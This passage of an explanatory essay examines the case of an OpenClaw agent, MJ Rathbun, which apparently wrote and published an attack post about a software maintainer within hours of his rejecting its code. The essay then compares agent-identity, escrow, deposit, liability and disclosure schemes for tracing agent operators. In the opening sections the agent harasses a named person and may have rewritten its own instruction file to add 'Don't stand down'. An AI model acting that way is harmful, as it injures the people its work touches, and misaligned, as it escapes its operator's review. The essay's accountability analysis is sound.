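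The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, schedule its own reminders and blog often. After that, the operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator told it to "act more professional" when it reported the angry reactions to the attack.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and is allowed to rewrite. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. Under the file's rules, the agent was also not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and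 Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

### How much the agent did unprompted

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The code submission, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. The long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and their style differed from the operator's, including the shape of the apostrophes.

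The speed, style and long hours are good evidence that a model wrote the text. They are weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because they would have been the same if the operator had typed "write a post about him" and left the rest to the agent. The main evidence that the operator didn't do this is their own statement, and they had a reason to play down their part. Their messages to the agent might have settled the question, but the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

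Nobody knows who wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" had appeared, so the agent may have added it. Who wrote the lines doesn't matter much for deciding who was responsible, because the operator let the agent rewrite its own instructions and publish without review.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar dispute, in which another agent blogged complaints about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

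### What Shambaugh could do about it

Shambaugh told his side on his blog. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account soon went inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he didn't think a witch hunt would help. The Wall Street Journal failed to identify the operator, according to Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*.

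People can get a remedy more easily from a publisher they can identify. The news site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article containing quotes that AI had made up, then withdrew it. The site had editors who could receive a complaint and a reputation to protect.

Some companies could probably have helped identify the operator. GitHub, the server's host and the model providers may have held email addresses, network addresses or payment records. In the United States, a person can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order these companies to disclose their records. But this costs money, and the plaintiff usually has to persuade a judge that the claim has merit. Even then, the records might lead only to a prepaid card or to someone abroad.

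### Moltbook's agents and their owners

MJ Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People write the files that set each Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas rather than independent actors.

Moltbook soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. Security researchers then found its database unprotected and counted only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI. The true number of owners may be lower than 17,000, since Moltbook identified them by email addresses and X accounts, and one person can have several of each.

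Most of the registered agents seem to have done nothing. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found posts or comments from 55,932 accounts over two weeks, less than 4% of the registered total. That is an average of about three accounts for each of the 17,000 owners. Activity was very uneven, and four accounts, coordinated to within a second, wrote 32% of all comments until Moltbook intervened.

Li also tried to work out which agents ran by themselves. OpenClaw typically wakes an agent every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap:

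irregularity = standard deviation of gaps / average gap

Li scored how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18. Gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 hours and 3.8 hours have the same average but give 1.2. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% seemed autonomous, 54.8% seemed human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

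A 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook happened to provide a test, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners. But an operator could program random delays, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, or prompt an agent by hand every four hours. Shambaugh overstates the study's finding by citing it as showing that humans posing as bots produced about 54% of Moltbook's activity. The figure counts agents, not activity, and irregular timing doesn't show that a human wrote the posts.

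*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) later found 175,036 agents on Moltbook but couldn't determine which were autonomous, because Moltbook didn't verify them.

Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). A Meta executive described Moltbook as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. Wiz's evidence indicates that the agents had been tethered to accounts, which is a much weaker link than one to human owners.

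### Three questions about an agent

A website may want to know whether a person is behind an agent, which agents belong to the same person, and who that person is if an agent does harm. Moltbook, for example, needed to know which agents shared an owner to interpret its numbers. Shambaugh already assumed that a person was behind MJ Rathbun, but would have needed that person's name to sue.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information attached to the identifier. The company that deploys the system would naturally issue the identifier and could withdraw it. This would work for an agent on a large company's platform, but MJ Rathbun's operator had deployed it privately and would have issued its identifier themselves.

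*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The agent presents credentials that identify it, its user and the actions the user has permitted, and the user can withdraw that permission. The service receives only the user information that the login provider passes on, and the provider may have only an email address. An operator with 60 email accounts could therefore appear as 60 users.

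*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises that design for depending on central providers, which store identity data in one place. It proposes a public list on a blockchain instead. An approved institution checks that the user is a real person, and the user then registers with a zero-knowledge proof that hides their name. Anyone can see which agents belong to the same user ID. The owner can deregister an agent, but its record remains.

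Each agent must also prove that its owner's face matched a stored template and that it is running the registered program and configuration. If MJ Rathbun had been registered with SOUL.md in its configuration, the blockchain would have recorded when the file changed, but not who changed it. On an ordinary laptop chip, the system took about 40 seconds to produce a proof for each turn of a conversation, so 100 turns would add more than an hour. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second.

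Lin, Zhang and colleagues want every consequence of an agent's actions to be traceable to a legally responsible person. But in their main text, they don't identify anyone who could match a user ID to a name. The institution that checked the user might be able to, if it kept the right records. One person could register several user IDs unless the institution also checks for duplicates.

World's AgentKit, launched in March 2026, is better at showing which agents share a person. Someone with a World ID, which requires an iris scan, can register one or many agents under it, according to Quartz. A public blockchain program called AgentBook links each agent's wallet, a key pair that signs messages and payments, to a verified human (Browserbase). Exa's *World AgentKit*, a guide from a search company that accepts it, describes what happens when an agent makes a request:

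1. Exa sends the agent a challenge.
2. The agent signs it with its wallet.
3. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous code for the owner, the humanId.
4. Exa counts the request against that humanId's allowance.

The site learns that a unique person is behind the agent, but not who. Because an agent registers only once and every site looks it up in the same AgentBook, two sites would presumably get the same humanId and could discover that they serve the same person. World ID prevents this by using different codes for different services, so AgentKit seems to give up some of that privacy.

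| Scheme | What it discloses, and to whom | Who can revoke it | Who could name the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | The agent instance and facts about it, to anyone dealing with it | The issuer | The issuer, if it knows its customer |
| Authenticated delegation | The user's login, the agent and its permissions, to the service | The user | The login provider, if it checked |
| Binding Agent ID | A user ID and its list of agents, to everyone | The owner | Perhaps the institution that checked the user |
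| AgentKit | An anonymous code for the owner, to any site that looks up the wallet | Each site can block the code; Exa's guide describes no way to withdraw a registration | Nobody, from the credential alone |

### One hundred agents, one allowance

Exa gives each verified person 100 free searches a month, however many agents they have. Suppose one person runs 100 agents that each make 50 searches a month, or 5,000 in total. If every agent had its own allowance, all the searches would be free. With a shared allowance, the owner pays for 4,900 searches, which comes to $49 at an illustrative price of one cent each.

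To get all 5,000 free, the owner would need 49 more credentials, which would cost $1,470 at the 2023 black-market price of $30 each. The limit works because each extra credential is worth only a dollar a month, so the purchase would take 30 months to pay for itself.

World demonstrated the same principle by giving away 500 hats, one per verified human, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*. Creating more agents didn't get anyone a second hat. In the first section's vote, 60 agents under one World ID would count as one vote, and the proposal would fail by 79 to 22.

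A shared allowance can also cause trouble for an honest owner. One faulty agent could use up the month's searches in an hour. If a site blocked the humanId because of that agent, the owner's other 99 agents would lose access too.

### Does a unique human mean an accountable one?

Unchained reports that World wants AgentKit to become the "accountability layer" for agents. World's product chief, Tiago Sada, described the badge more modestly as showing that someone is "a real and a unique human", and said sites can still block people they suspect of bad faith (eWeek's *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions*).

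If GitHub had required AgentKit in February, matplotlib could have blocked the operator's humanId, which would also have blocked a second agent under the same World ID. GitHub could have closed the blog, which it hosted. These measures provide a form of accountability for anyone who wants to keep using GitHub, but they would have mattered less to someone whose experiment was already over.

Shambaugh still wouldn't have had anyone to sue. An anonymous credential such as a humanId is enough to enforce a limit or a ban, but compensation and prosecution aren't possible unless someone can reveal the person behind it. Even then, that person might have rented the credential out to someone else.

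Some newer proposals make a person responsible for an agent without making them identifiable. IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), an early draft, gives each agent a "human identity root", the person who ultimately bears responsibility for it, but defines this as a role, not an account or a global identifier. KYA-OS, described in Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, is meant to let a service know which agent has arrived, who sent it and whether that person authorised its actions. Whether the sender can be traced to a legal name depends on how carefully someone checked their identity.

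### Escrowed identity

With escrowed identity, websites see a pseudonym, while a trusted party knows the operator's name and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Under this scheme, Shambaugh could have shown the attack to a judge, who would have decided whether to reveal the operator.

A single escrow holder is an obvious target for hackers and governments. To reduce the risk, a system could encrypt the name and split the key among five organisations, so that any three together can decrypt the name. If each organisation has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are is about 0.1%. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a court asks, at least three will be available 99% of the time.

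That calculation fails if one government can give orders to three of the five organisations. Whistleblowers and dissidents would then depend on that government's restraint, a danger that Adler and colleagues also saw in state-issued credentials. Spreading the organisations across several countries would protect these people better. However, it would slow down legitimate requests, and countries disagree about what counts as defamation.

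Some people also object that abusers won't register their agents, as a Hacker News commenter argued about the matplotlib case. Registration, like bot allowlists, would do little to stop them on a forum that admits ordinary human accounts.

### Deposits

A deposit could provide some compensation without revealing the operator's name. The operator pays it before the agent acts and loses it if the agent causes harm. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that projects charge agents $100 in Bitcoin for each code submission. If the money were refundable, the operator of a well-behaved agent would lose only the interest, about $5 a year at 5%. An operator with 100 agents would have to tie up $10,000.

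Let D be the deposit, q the chance that the operator loses it after misbehaving, and g what the misbehaviour is worth to them. The deposit deters a purely self-interested operator if:

q × D > g

If q is 25% and an attack is worth $20 to the operator, any deposit above $80 is enough. If the attack is worth $1,000, the deposit must exceed $4,000, which would shut out most honest contributors. Even a $100 deposit might be more than a student can spare.

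Someone also has to decide when an operator forfeits the deposit. If the maintainers keep forfeited deposits, they gain by finding fault. An outside arbitrator's fee could exceed the deposit. A rich operator may also treat $100 as the price of attacking someone.

### Liability for operators and platforms

Lin, Zhang and colleagues argue that responsibility has to rest with a person or organisation, because the law doesn't recognise an AI system as a legal subject. Holding operators liable would give them a reason to review posts and limit what their agents can do. MJ Rathbun's operator could have required approval for any post that named a person, which would have taken a few minutes a week. An operator chooses whether to let an agent publish, while the person it attacks has no say. That is a reply to the objection that an operator can't foresee everything an agent will write, especially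 if the agent can edit its own instructions. Finding the operator is the harder problem in this case.

Lawmakers could instead make platforms liable when they host agents whose operators nobody can identify, which would give platforms a reason to check names or demand deposits. In the United States this would require a change to Section 230, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Platforms would probably also ban agents completely or ask everyone for identification, since they can't reliably distinguish agents from people. Large companies could afford the checks more easily than volunteer-run forums.

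Holding model providers responsible is less promising, because MJ Rathbun used several of them and an operator who downloads a model doesn't need a provider. The server host could be easier to hold responsible, since it usually has to collect payment, but an agent can also run on a home computer.

### Disclosure laws

Several recent laws require some bots to disclose that they are artificial. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses that use a chatbot to tell consumers it isn't human if they could otherwise be misled into thinking it is. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice from companion chatbots and lets injured users sue the company that runs them. California's broader bot law, in force since 2019, covers only bots that hide their artificial identity to influence a sale or a vote.

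Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires some publishers of AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

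None of these laws requires operators to register an agent or give their own names. The laws would have made little difference to Shambaugh, who knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI agent.
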